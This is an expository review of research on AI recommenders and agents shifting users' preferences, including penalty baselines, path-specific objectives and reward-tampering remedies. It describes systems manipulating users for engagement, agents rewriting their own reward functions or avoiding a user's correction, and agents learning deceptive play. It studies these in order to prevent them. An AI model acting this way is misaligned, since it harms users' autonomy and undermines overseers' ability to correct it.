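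The comparison with an all-seeing user also fails because someone who could see the whole library would go straight to what she wanted instead of choosing from ten random videos. A large random sample does represent the library fairly, but her viewing would look more like the output of a perfectly faithful personal recommender than like a random feed. The two could affect her preferences quite differently. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a person who always consumes the item that exactly matches her tastes keeps the same preferences. If her sensitivity is constant, random items keep changing her preferences, which never settle.

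Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, came closer to the ideal by showing simulated users every document in the collection, one at a time, and recording a score for each before any recommender was involved. They then trained various recommenders and measured what proportion of the documents users clicked were among their original favourites. This proportion tended to be lower for recommenders that got more clicks. One way recommenders got clicks was to place an item beside similar but worse ones, which made it look better than it would have alone. However, this procedure records only users' initial preferences, so it cannot show how the preferences of a user who sees every document would change. It also needs users who can look at everything without being changed by it, which is possible only in a simulation.

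A random feed also depends on what is in the library. If half of the videos on Ines's app are sensational because last year's algorithm rewarded their makers, a random feed will be half sensational, and the earlier algorithm's influence will count as natural. The company could also change the baseline by buying or deleting videos.

Other models also show that random content can have strong effects. In *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) used the same rule of attraction and repulsion as Dean and Morgenstern. They proved that if opinions start out evenly spread in all directions and everyone receives the same sequence of random messages, the population splits into two equal clusters with opposite opinions. This result applies more to a broadcast than to a personal feed. If each person received separate random messages, the symmetry of the model would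 keep the population evenly spread, though each person's opinions would still change. Users also drift under a random policy in the simulation covered in the next section.

A random feed can be harmful too. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), a policy that picked items uniformly at random had the worst harm score of the four policies compared on a dataset of action films, 0.162 against 0.055 for the best. It also had the lowest click rate, 0.487 against 0.810.

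A random feed is effectively a recommender that doesn't tailor items to its user. Comparing a system with it shows what difference the system's targeting makes, but leaves out any effect that the two feeds share. The comparison can also penalise a system that leaves a user's preferences unchanged. Suppose a random feed would have moved a user from 130° to 80°, while another system keeps her at 130° and shows her items that match. Each item is worth 1 under her actual preferences and 0.64 under those she would have had with the random feed, so the distance grows by 0.36 at every step even though she has not changed. A chronological feed, which later social media experiments used, is another candidate for "no algorithm", but it has its own problems.

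### Simulated users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users so that they could check its estimates against the users' true preferences. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, divided into 36 segments of 10°. In slides for a conference talk, they illustrated the range of preferences with sensationalised news at one end and dry journalism at the other.

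At each step the simulated user sees a slate and picks one item from it. She is more likely to pick a type of item the more she likes it and the more common it is in the slate. She then forms an expectation about future slates that exaggerates whatever was common in this one. If 60 per cent of a slate is one type of item and 40 per cent is another, she expects a mix of about 77 to 23 from then on. Finally, she adopts new preferences, favouring ones that she expects the coming feed to satisfy, but giving nine times as much weight to what she already likes. This step follows an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. A recommender can therefore change users' preferences by showing them a lot of one type of item, because they come to expect more of it and adapt.

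All users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. The circle has two points of attraction, at 80° and 270°. Users near these points choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them, and this effect is stronger at 270°. Under the random feed, most users drift to 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement instead gathers users at 270°. A myopic recommender, which maximises engagement only at the next step, also pushes them towards 270°, but less strongly.

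The researchers chose these settings so that a system would gain by changing its users, and they say that not all real settings will have this property. The simulation can therefore show whether the method detects and reduces this influence, but not how common it is. The "natural" drift towards 80° also results from where the researchers put the attractions.

The random feed in this simulation is also a better substitute for full information than a real random feed could be. Each slate is a set of proportions, and the random recommender always offers every direction in equal proportion, as in the library. The user can therefore choose from the whole range at every step, and nothing distorts her expectations about future slates. A real feed that drew ten videos from a million would have neither property. The simulation does not model life without a recommender, though, because users must pick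 something at every step. Carroll and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that adding an option to choose nothing could fix it.

### What the penalty changed

The researchers first trained four recommenders with full access to the true model of the users. The figures below give the total value of the items users chose, measured under each set of preferences and averaged over 1,000 runs. An item can be worth at most 1 at any step.

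| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning has the highest engagement of the four, but engagement figures don't show how users would have judged their eventual choices by other preferences. With their initial preferences, they would have been indifferent to those choices (−0.08). With the preferences they would have developed under a random feed, they would have mildly disliked them (−1.09).

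With the penalty, the same training method produced a system that scored 6.21 under starting preferences and 4.57 under random-feed preferences. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower engagement, but few companies would regard a 30 per cent fall as slight.

The last column also shows how loosely the formula measures distance. The chosen items were worth 5.28 under the users' actual preferences and 6.21 under their starting preferences, so the distance from the starting preferences was −0.93. The users' preferences had shifted or scattered somewhat while the system kept serving content that suited their starting preferences better, and the negative distance counted as a bonus.

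The penalised system has the highest sum, as expected, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. They also treat the sum as a better guide to true value than any of its parts, so the comparison doesn't give independent evidence that users were better off. The unpenalised system trained for the long term did worse on the sum than the myopic one, which is more informative because the researchers trained neither of them on it. The individual rows are also useful because they show the trade-off between engagement and fidelity to each baseline.

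### Estimating the baseline from clicks

A real company doesn't have the true model of its users. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories and checked it on another 2,500. The histories contained only the slates and the users' choices, which a company could record. The researchers assumed they knew how preferences turn into choices, because without an assumption of this kind many different preferences could explain the same clicks. The network's predictions remained good when this assumption was somewhat wrong and got worse when it was very wrong.

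Computing the random-feed baseline for a particular user takes two steps. One network estimates her initial preferences from her later choices. Another uses that estimate to predict what she would have come to prefer under the random feed. These predictions were generally less accurate than those for the researchers' other tasks, partly because errors in the first step carry over into the second.

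They then used the learned model to train new recommenders without access to the true users, and to estimate the scores of all the recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. The sums below can be compared with the true sums.

| System | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, unpenalised | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, penalised | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the learned model, unpenalised | 3.36 | 7.17 |
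| Trained on the learned model, penalised | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalised system trained on the learned model had a true sum of 15.52, almost as good as the one trained on the true users. The estimates put both penalised systems well ahead of both unpenalised ones, which is what a company would need to choose between penalised and unpenalised systems. However, they reversed the order of the two penalised systems.

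The estimates were least reliable for the systems that most needed checking. The true score of the first unpenalised system under random-feed preferences was −1.09, but the estimate was 2.05. For the unpenalised system trained on the learned model, the true score was −1.83 and the estimate was 1.48. In both cases, the model predicted that users whose preferences had developed under a random feed would like the content, when they would have disliked it. A company that looked only at the estimated score would have seen no sign of a problem.

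These errors occurred even though the training data were unusually favourable. In half of the histories, the recommender offered the random feed's slate 80 per cent of the time, so the network saw that slate in at least 40 per cent of steps. Commercial feeds are designed to avoid showing people random content, so a company that wanted such data would have to give some users a noticeably worse service.

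### Using two baselines as a hedge

Carroll and colleagues recognise that neither baseline is right by itself. Training a system only to minimise distance from the starting preferences would push it to keep people as they were, which they say nobody wants. Training on engagement alone assigns no value, positive or negative, to changing users. They add the scores together, which they describe as hedging their bets, in the hope of getting a system that does reasonably well under several plausible ideas of what is good for the user.

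Equal weighting is a substantive choice, even though it looks neutral. It assumes that one unit of value to the actual person is worth the same as one unit to a person who no longer exists or never did. It also puts two thirds of the total weight on preferences the system did not shape. Because the three scores are sums of the same kind, adding an item's ratings under each set of preferences is the same as rating it once under the three sets combined. If January's Ines and the Ines of the random feed would both prefer cooking, their preferences get twice the weight of those of the actual Ines, who wants politics.

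The simulation was an easy test of using both baselines, because they led to similar judgments. Users' preferences started at 130° and would have drifted to 80°, so an item at 105° would score 0.91 under both. Unpenalised reinforcement learning took users to 270°, where an item scores −0.77 under their initial preferences and −0.98 under the preferences they would have drifted to, so that system does badly under either baseline. The paper reports no system trained against only one baseline, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the result.

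If the baselines disagree, adding their scores can reward a system for giving users preferences that they neither had at the start nor would have developed under the random feed. Suppose the random feed would have moved a user from 130° to 270°. A system that keeps her at 130° and shows her matching items scores 1 for engagement, 1 under her starting preferences and −0.77 under the random-feed baseline, for a total of 1.23. A system that moves her to 270° and shows her matching items also gets 1.23, with the last two scores exchanged. But one that moves her to 200° and shows her items that match gets 1.68, because 200° is only 70° from each baseline. If the system can move her freely, it therefore still has an incentive to change her preferences.

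### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree that designers should penalise the wrong kind of preference shift, but find it inadequate to define a natural shift as one that would occur under a random feed. Their main objection applies to both baselines, because neither accounts for which preferences a user wants to have. One author, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually won him over with good mushroom recipes would move him away from his initial preferences, and probably from wherever a random feed would have left him, so the penalty would discourage it from giving him what he wants.

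They conclude that a system must learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Knowing what caused a change is not enough. People may also care how a change comes about, and be happy to acquire a taste through study but resent acquiring it through a trick. They suggest, among other things, that the recommender predict how an item would affect the user and ask permission before showing it, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

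Carroll and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to list every acceptable change, and that a cautious system will sometimes refuse a good one. That is a fair defence if the penalty only flags systems for closer inspection. It is weaker when developers use the penalty to train the system, because then nobody reviews the individual cases, and the system shows fewer mushrooms to the man who wants to like them.

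Relying on meta-preferences still requires a comparison. Ashton and Franklin regard them as more stable than ordinary preferences, but acknowledge that a recommender might aim to change them instead and so gain permission for everything else. Detecting that would require knowing what meta-preferences the user would have had without the recommender. Asking for permission also depends on accurately forecasting how an item will change someone. Such forecasts can be wrong even for simulated users in a two-dimensional world. Carroll and colleagues' model wrongly predicted that users who had developed under a random feed would like the content from both unpenalised systems.

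## Training on imagined preferences: path-specific objectives

Under a penalty, a recommender scores better by keeping Ines's preferences close to the baseline, so it has a reason to manage them. Farquhar and colleagues removed that reason by using her baseline preferences to score the system, whatever it actually did to her. Its score therefore doesn't rise if it makes her easier to please, or fall if her sister gets her interested in politics.

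Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already pointed out that having no incentive to change someone's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They thought having no incentive to change them was often better, since people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### Delicate state

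Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world's state "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. A part is subtle if designers would struggle to write a reward for it. Preferences are subtle because there may be no agreed ranking of better and worse ones, and it may be wrong for a company to impose one. A part is manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. The rest of the state, such as the cost of the bandwidth that Ines's videos use, is "robust", and designers can reward it in the ordinary way.

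The method removes only the incentive to influence the delicate state, so its safety depends on a third property, stability. A delicate state is stable if behaviour that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They hypothesise that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. They say that stability is hard to prove, though one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to disprove it.

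### Cutting the arrows

The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and the agent's actions and rewards have their own symbols. For Ines's app, each time step has four main parts:

- *Z*ₜ, her preferences (the delicate state)
- *S*ₜ, everything else that matters, such as whether she still uses the app (the robust state)
- *A*ₜ, the items the app shows her
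- *R*ₜ, the reward from her clicks

Her preferences, the rest of the state and the items shown all affect the reward. They also affect her preferences and the rest of the state at the next step.

An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it has a reason to influence that variable as a means to reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a diagram with a single decision, this incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward, whatever the numbers are. Ines's app has such a path, which runs from the items it shows, through her preferences, to her later clicks. The path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

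Farquhar and colleagues remove the path by deleting the arrows that run from the app's actions and from the robust state to future preferences. The second deletion is needed to remove indirect influence, such as the app getting Ines to join a group whose members then change her mind. Both deletions apply only to the model the designer uses for scoring, so these influences still exist in real life. Wherever the model needs her preferences, the designer fills in a baseline value.

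Let *a* be the action under consideration, *ā* a default action, and Z_ā the course her preferences would have taken after the default. The agent chooses *a* to maximise the expected value of

U(π, Z_ā, a)

which is the total reward if it takes action *a* now and follows policy π afterwards, while her preferences follow Z_ā. The action still has its usual effects on everything except her preferences.

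The designer has to estimate Z_ā, and the estimate must not depend on the current action or anything that follows from it. If the designer filled in the baseline from a survey that Ines answers after seeing the feed, the app could raise its score by changing her answers, which would restore the deleted path. The estimate also must not depend on the policy being trained, or the standard guarantees that training will converge no longer apply.

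A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a simple numerical example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on any cat post. She has only a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a first panda post, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the others. Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 2 clicks, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts, so an ordinary system shows pandas. If the designer instead scores the system using the user's original tastes, every panda post has a 40 per cent chance of a click and the five bring an average of only 0.66, so the system shows cats.

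This goes further than the penalised recommender of 2022, which rated items by baseline preferences but counted the items that users actually chose. Those choices depended on users' current preferences, so the recommender could still gain by influencing those preferences.

### Three ways to fill in the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to choose a value for z̄, the user's preferences *n* steps ahead. The symbol ~ means "drawn from the distribution".

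- *Policy baseline*: z̄ ~ p_π̄(Zₜ₊ₙ | sₜ, zₜ). The designer simulates a trusted policy π̄ from the current state and uses the preferences that result.
- *State baseline*: z̄ ~ p̂(zₜ₊ₙ | zₜ, sₜ). The designer uses a rule, p̂, for how preferences usually develop, without specifying a policy that would produce that development.
- *Fixed state*: z̄ = zₜ. The designer assumes that preferences stay as they are.

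They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The state baseline requires knowing how preferences tend to change. Fixing the state is the simplest option and suits cases where little change is likely. If the designer instead lets the preferences respond to the agent's real actions, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning, with its usual incentive to influence those preferences.

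All three formulas start from the current state, so in June they start from Ines as she is in June. But the paper's text gives the *initial* preferences as an example of a fixed state, and its recommendation experiment uses them throughout. The two versions differ much as a stepwise baseline differs from one that runs from the beginning.

Suppose Bob starts out hating conspiracy theories, and then a friend converts him. If the designer renews the baseline, each conspiracy theory is now worth 100 points and the system shows them. If the designer keeps his initial preferences, each one is still worth −100 points and the system never shows them, even if Bob asks for them. But a renewed baseline includes any change in a person's preferences, even one the system caused by accident.

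Renewing the baseline is less risky with a path-specific objective than with a penalty. Under a stepwise penalty, an app could gain by shifting Ines's preferences a little each month. A path-specific objective removes that gain because it scores each decision with preferences the decision can't affect. Accidental changes can still add up, though, and each one becomes part of the next starting point.

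### The person on the path

The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and trying the short way achieves nothing while they are there. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns 0 points and clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state in this example.

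An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A designer who had foreseen this could subtract 11 points for barging, which would bring that total to −1 and make the long way better. The path-specific agent takes the long way without this penalty, because the designer scores its plans as if the person stays on the path. Under that scoring, barging doesn't clear the short way, so the short way is worth 0 and the long way is worth 1.

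Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, the agent took the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 with the 11-point penalty included. They say people often want this flexibility. After an accidental push, the total including the penalty is −1 if the agent takes the short way and −10 if it takes the long way.

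This behaviour depends on the designer renewing the baseline. If the designer instead kept the person's original position in the score, the short way would look worthless even when clear, and the agent would take the long way.

The example has no action for pulling the person out of the river. If it had one, the objective would give the agent no credit for using it, because the agent's actions can't change the person's position in the scoring model. Similarly, an app would have no reason to give Ines a craving for outrage, but if it did so by accident, it would go on feeding the craving because it would have no reason to help her lose it.

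### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type's interest in an article type sets the chance of a click, and its loyalty determines how often users of that type turn up. Clicking on an article increases loyalty, while seeing one increases interest in that type of article, whether or not the user clicks. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, assuming that a company may win loyal users through good service but shouldn't try to change their tastes.

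The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. That training alone did not reward them for making users more predictable later. The incentive came from population-based training, in which copies of the best recommenders periodically replace the worst. A recommender that has made its users more predictable is more likely to be copied. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to their own recommenders, users' interests changed faster and further.

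Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used in the contest, so that it measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had followed a baseline. They tried three:

- the users' initial interests
- the interests users would have developed under a recommender that chose articles uniformly at random
- a rule by which each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step

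Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with no intervention. The policy baseline, which used the random recommender, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

The choice of baseline can still matter despite this near tie. Any baseline that the recommender can't affect, even a stranger's interests, removes the incentive, but the choice affects how well the recommendations suit the user. The three baselines may not have differed much in this simulation, because each viewing changed interests only slightly. The experiment also measured drift from users' starting interests whichever baseline was used in training, so all three were judged by the starting-preference baseline.

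None of them stopped the drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which in this simulation makes them like it more. This happens even if the recommender has no incentive to change anyone. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, these users' preferences are unstable, and removing the incentive isn't enough to make the system safe.

### Drift under a random recommender

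Even a random recommender caused some drift. Each time a user views an article, Krueger and colleagues' simulation adds 0.003 to her interest in that type of article, then rescales her ten interests so that their squares add up to 1. A random recommender adds to all ten equally on average, so they gradually even out.

Suppose a user always clicks on cooking and never on anything else. Under this rule, after 700 random recommendations she would click on cooking about 86 per cent of the time and on each of the other nine types about 17 per cent of the time. Eventually she would click on every type about 32 per cent of the time, so the random feed would have left her with no favourite.

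Interests in this simulation change only when a recommender shows something. Without a recommender they would stay where they started, so the no-AI baseline and the starting-preference baseline are the same, and the random-policy baseline differs from both. It is therefore wrong to call a random policy "no influence" in this simulation. Measuring influence against the random-policy baseline would show none for the random feed, but only because the feed is being compared with itself.

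A path-specific objective can still use a random policy as its baseline. The baseline removes the incentive as long as it is outside the agent's control, even if it includes plenty of influence from elsewhere. The drawback is that the system then serves the preferences a random feed would have produced. If the designer runs the random policy from the beginning for long enough, the imagined cooking enthusiast ends up liking every type of article equally. Good and bad recommendations then get the same score, even though the real user may still care only about cooking.

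### Influence that gets round the cut

The designer can replace Ines's preferences in the model, but other things about her may carry the same information. To show how this could defeat the method, Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. The game's maker wants to sell expensive weapons. If a new player loses to a skilled opponent with a flashy mace, he may conclude that the mace is the key to winning and buy one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good.

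To stop this manipulation, the designer scores each match using the player's original opinion of the weapons. But watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use a mace. In all the company's data, players who learn about maces also come to overrate them. A model could attribute the purchases to the changed opinion or to the new skill, and both explanations fit the data perfectly. If the model attributes them to the skill, using the original opinion makes no difference, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces.

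More data would help only if it included players who had learned to use the mace without coming to overrate it. Such players may be very unusual. One could be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of every player on him. In a reply, Everitt's group agreed that removing the incentive does not protect a variable from side effects. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because the system could learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

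For Ines, the designer would have to decide whether her knowledge of politicians, her mood and her beliefs about the economy count as preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that current methods for learning what people want also pick up beliefs, moods and biases, and they expect separating these from preferences to be very difficult.

Experiments can't measure the score either, except for effects one step ahead. Over a longer period, Ines would have to see the political feed, so that the rest of her life could respond to it, and also not see it, so that her preferences could develop without it. A simulator can combine these two conditions. Without one, the designer needs further assumptions about how they fit together.

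Cutting the path also blocks influence that people would welcome. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund tested path-specific objectives in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). In the first, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learned to defend even when weak, to look strong. When the researchers removed the effect of its choice on the opponent during training, it learned to play honestly.

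In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on what the number is. All of the agent's reward depends on the partner's bet. With that path removed, every strategy had the same score and the agent learned nothing. An alternative method checked each new policy for deception and kept a known safe policy unless the new one passed. It found the best honest strategy in both games. A tutor whose only reward came from Ines's growing interest in statistics would also learn nothing if the path through her interest were removed.

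### The baselines in earlier proposals

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods can be read as ways of filling in a delicate state. Many of these methods were meant to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into reward. In those cases, the delicate state is the reward function instead of Ines's preferences.

| Proposal | What the designer fills in | Baseline |
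|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed safe policy | Default policy |
| Uninfluenceable reward learning, counterfactual version | The reward function that the agent would have learned under a default policy, or that people would have chosen without the agent | Default policy or no AI |
| Current-reward optimisation | The reward function at the time of each decision | Current state, renewed each time |
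| Frozen preference model | The original user's preferences | Starting preferences |
| Context swapping | Users whom other recommenders have influenced | Default policy, loosely applied |

The first and third come from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). In its example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the mistake if the agent visits her. The agent can also change the reward function on its own, and an ordinary agent does so to earn points for both rocks and diamonds. With a counterfactual reward function, the designer specifies a safe policy of going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that she would have corrected the mistake under that policy, so it collects diamonds.

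The same method can make an agent ignore a real correction that would not have happened under the safe policy. If Ines complained in June that her feed was too political, an app using a no-AI baseline could disregard the complaint, because without the app she would have had no feed to complain about.

Under current-reward optimisation, renewing the baseline can bring interference back. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, but foresees that it will later act on a different one, has a reason to prevent the change. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function will stay the same doesn't avoid her, and ends up collecting diamonds. Path-specific objectives avoid this problem because the scoring model has no arrow from the agent's actions to the delicate state, so the agent has no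 incentive to preserve that state or to change it.

Everitt and colleagues propose using a frozen preference model for recommenders. They would reward a system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the original user, instead of her actual clicks. The model must not include the effects of posts she has already read, so they suggest training it to predict how she would respond to each post on its own. One commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objected that collecting data from only one post per user would leave far less to learn from. Even with such data, the "original" user is the user as she was when the data were collected, after years of reading other feeds.

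In context swapping, Krueger and colleagues train several systems in parallel and repeatedly move them between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of any change one system makes go to another. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in their simplest tests but did not work for recommendations. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, it slowed the drift at first but increased it later, partly because it made the recommenders more accurate. They point out that each system eventually returns to users it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Context swapping also gives a poor baseline if all the recommenders push people the same way, since the users each one inherits have already been pushed.

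Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if what the agent learns to pursue depends only on facts that it can't change. They illustrate this with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the agent is told to pursue what someone wrote an hour ago, which is a starting-state baseline, it can't influence the reward. If it is told to pursue whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own reward. Under a no-AI baseline, it is told to pursue what someone *would* have written had it never been switched on, so it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing from doing so.

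Their general method works with any default policy, and one of their experiments shows how much the designer's choice matters. An agent asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and loses 0.1 for each step it takes. The father is closer than the mother. When the parents' answers were independent and equally likely to be either career, an ordinary agent asked the father and followed his advice, earning 5.2 on average by its own estimate. But the researchers had made asking the mother the default policy, so her answer counted as the correct one. By that standard, the ordinary agent averaged 2.45, while the uninfluenceable agent, which asked the mother, averaged 5.0. If they had made asking the father the default, the ordinary agent would have been right.

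## Changing reward functions and the policy of doing nothing

In that experiment, the researchers decided which parent's answer was correct by choosing a default policy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use a system that does nothing as the default in every case, and define influence as a departure from it. They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whether the system is scored by the person's judgement at the start, at the end, or as it would have been without the system. They find that each objective either gives the system reasons to change people in ways they might object to or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing.

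In the first example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her some fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier instructions or her later ones, but not both.

### A reward function that the system can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function vary. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

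M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions the system can take, and Θ is the set of the person's possible mental states. Each mental state θ has its own reward function, where R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that the person, when in θ, puts on the system taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given s, θ and a. This probability depends on the action, so the system can change the person's reward function in the same way as it can move a vase.

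One could object that an ordinary Markov decision process can already do this if the designer includes θ in the state. Carroll and colleagues reply that someone must still decide which θ scores each step. Even scoring June's videos by Ines's judgement in June is a choice, though it may look like the natural one. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once the designer has chosen, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process whose state includes the whole history so far. The new model therefore can't solve anything that the old one couldn't, but it makes the designer's choice visible.

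### Influence as any difference from inaction

Let ξ^θ stand for the person's sequence of mental states, θ₀, θ₁ and so on up to the last step, and let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

In words, the probabilities of the sequences differ from what they would be if the system did nothing. This is the strictest form of the no-AI baseline, in which any difference counts, however small or welcome. Preventing a change counts too. If Ines would have taken up politics without the app, but the app keeps her watching cooking videos, it is influencing her.

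An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This is broader than the instrumental control incentive of Everitt and colleagues, which exists only if the system can gain by controlling the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly. If random actions happen to change what people want, the objective creates an incentive for influence in the broad sense, even though changing people doesn't increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad sense because accidental influence can also do harm, as when users' interests drifted in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

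Even this strict definition can miss influence, because it compares probabilities rather than what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose that without the app, Ines has even odds of ending up on either side of a dispute. If the app always moved her to the side she would otherwise have rejected, the odds would still be even, so by this definition the app would have no influence.

### Bob's two sets of scores

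In the full version of the conspiracy example, Bob has two reward functions, one from before he became a conspiracy theorist and one from after.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories once converts him into a believer, and one step without them turns him back. Original Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and converted Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing. Over ten steps, original Bob's reward function gives 100 for always doing nothing and −1,000 for always showing him conspiracy theories. Converted Bob's gives −1,000 and 1,000. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" when, as here, no policy is best by every reward function the person could have.

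*Real-time reward* scores each step by the person's judgement at that step, and it still favours converting Bob. Over ten steps, converting him earns 800 and doing nothing earns 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the person can undergo one irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon causes the change.

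Original Bob could score conversion far below −100 to reflect how bad he thinks it is, as a defender of real-time reward might suggest, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would go on outbidding each other. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both. In another toy example, a person's original reward function gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, while the changed one gives 25 and 20. By either function, inaction is better by 5 points. Yet over ten steps inaction earns 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185, because the changed person scores everything higher. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgement on which both versions agree, though one could argue that the changed person really is happier.

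*Initial reward* scores every step by the person's judgement at the start, which is the starting-preference baseline. The best policy is to do nothing if the system starts with original Bob, but to show him conspiracy theories at every step if he is already a conspiracy theorist. If he recovered, the system would convert him again, because the score still depends on his starting judgement. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wants at the beginning, which might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

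*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a similar loss in a model of whole populations, where tying AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences lowered the population's utility under a variety of conditions. It suggests that updating the system's picture of its users more quickly could offset some of the loss. But Carroll and colleagues had already pointed out that once a system has locked someone into a preference, asking him again may just produce the same answer.

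*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the reward functions the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Original Bob would have stayed as he was, so the best policy is again to do nothing. The result differs from the result under initial reward if Bob starts out converted. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so the best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once and then stop. But a system that makes a new plan at every step never stops, because Bob is still converted after each showing and so each new plan begins with another.

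*Constrained real-time reward* again scores by the person's current judgement, but allows only policies under which the person's reward functions develop exactly as they would under inaction. For Bob, the only such policy is inaction. An app with many videos to choose from could in principle still do something useful, such as finding Ines a better recipe, if her preferences developed as they would under inaction. But nearly anything she watches might slightly alter how they develop, and the constraint rules out even slight changes.

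### When every version of the person has a veto

The constraint also rules out changes that everyone would welcome, which is awkward for tutors and therapists, whose job is to change people. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a criterion that permits some influence. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the person in mental state θ. Every version of the person must find the policy at least as good as inaction. The full objective, which they call ParetoUD, also requires the policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass. This means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

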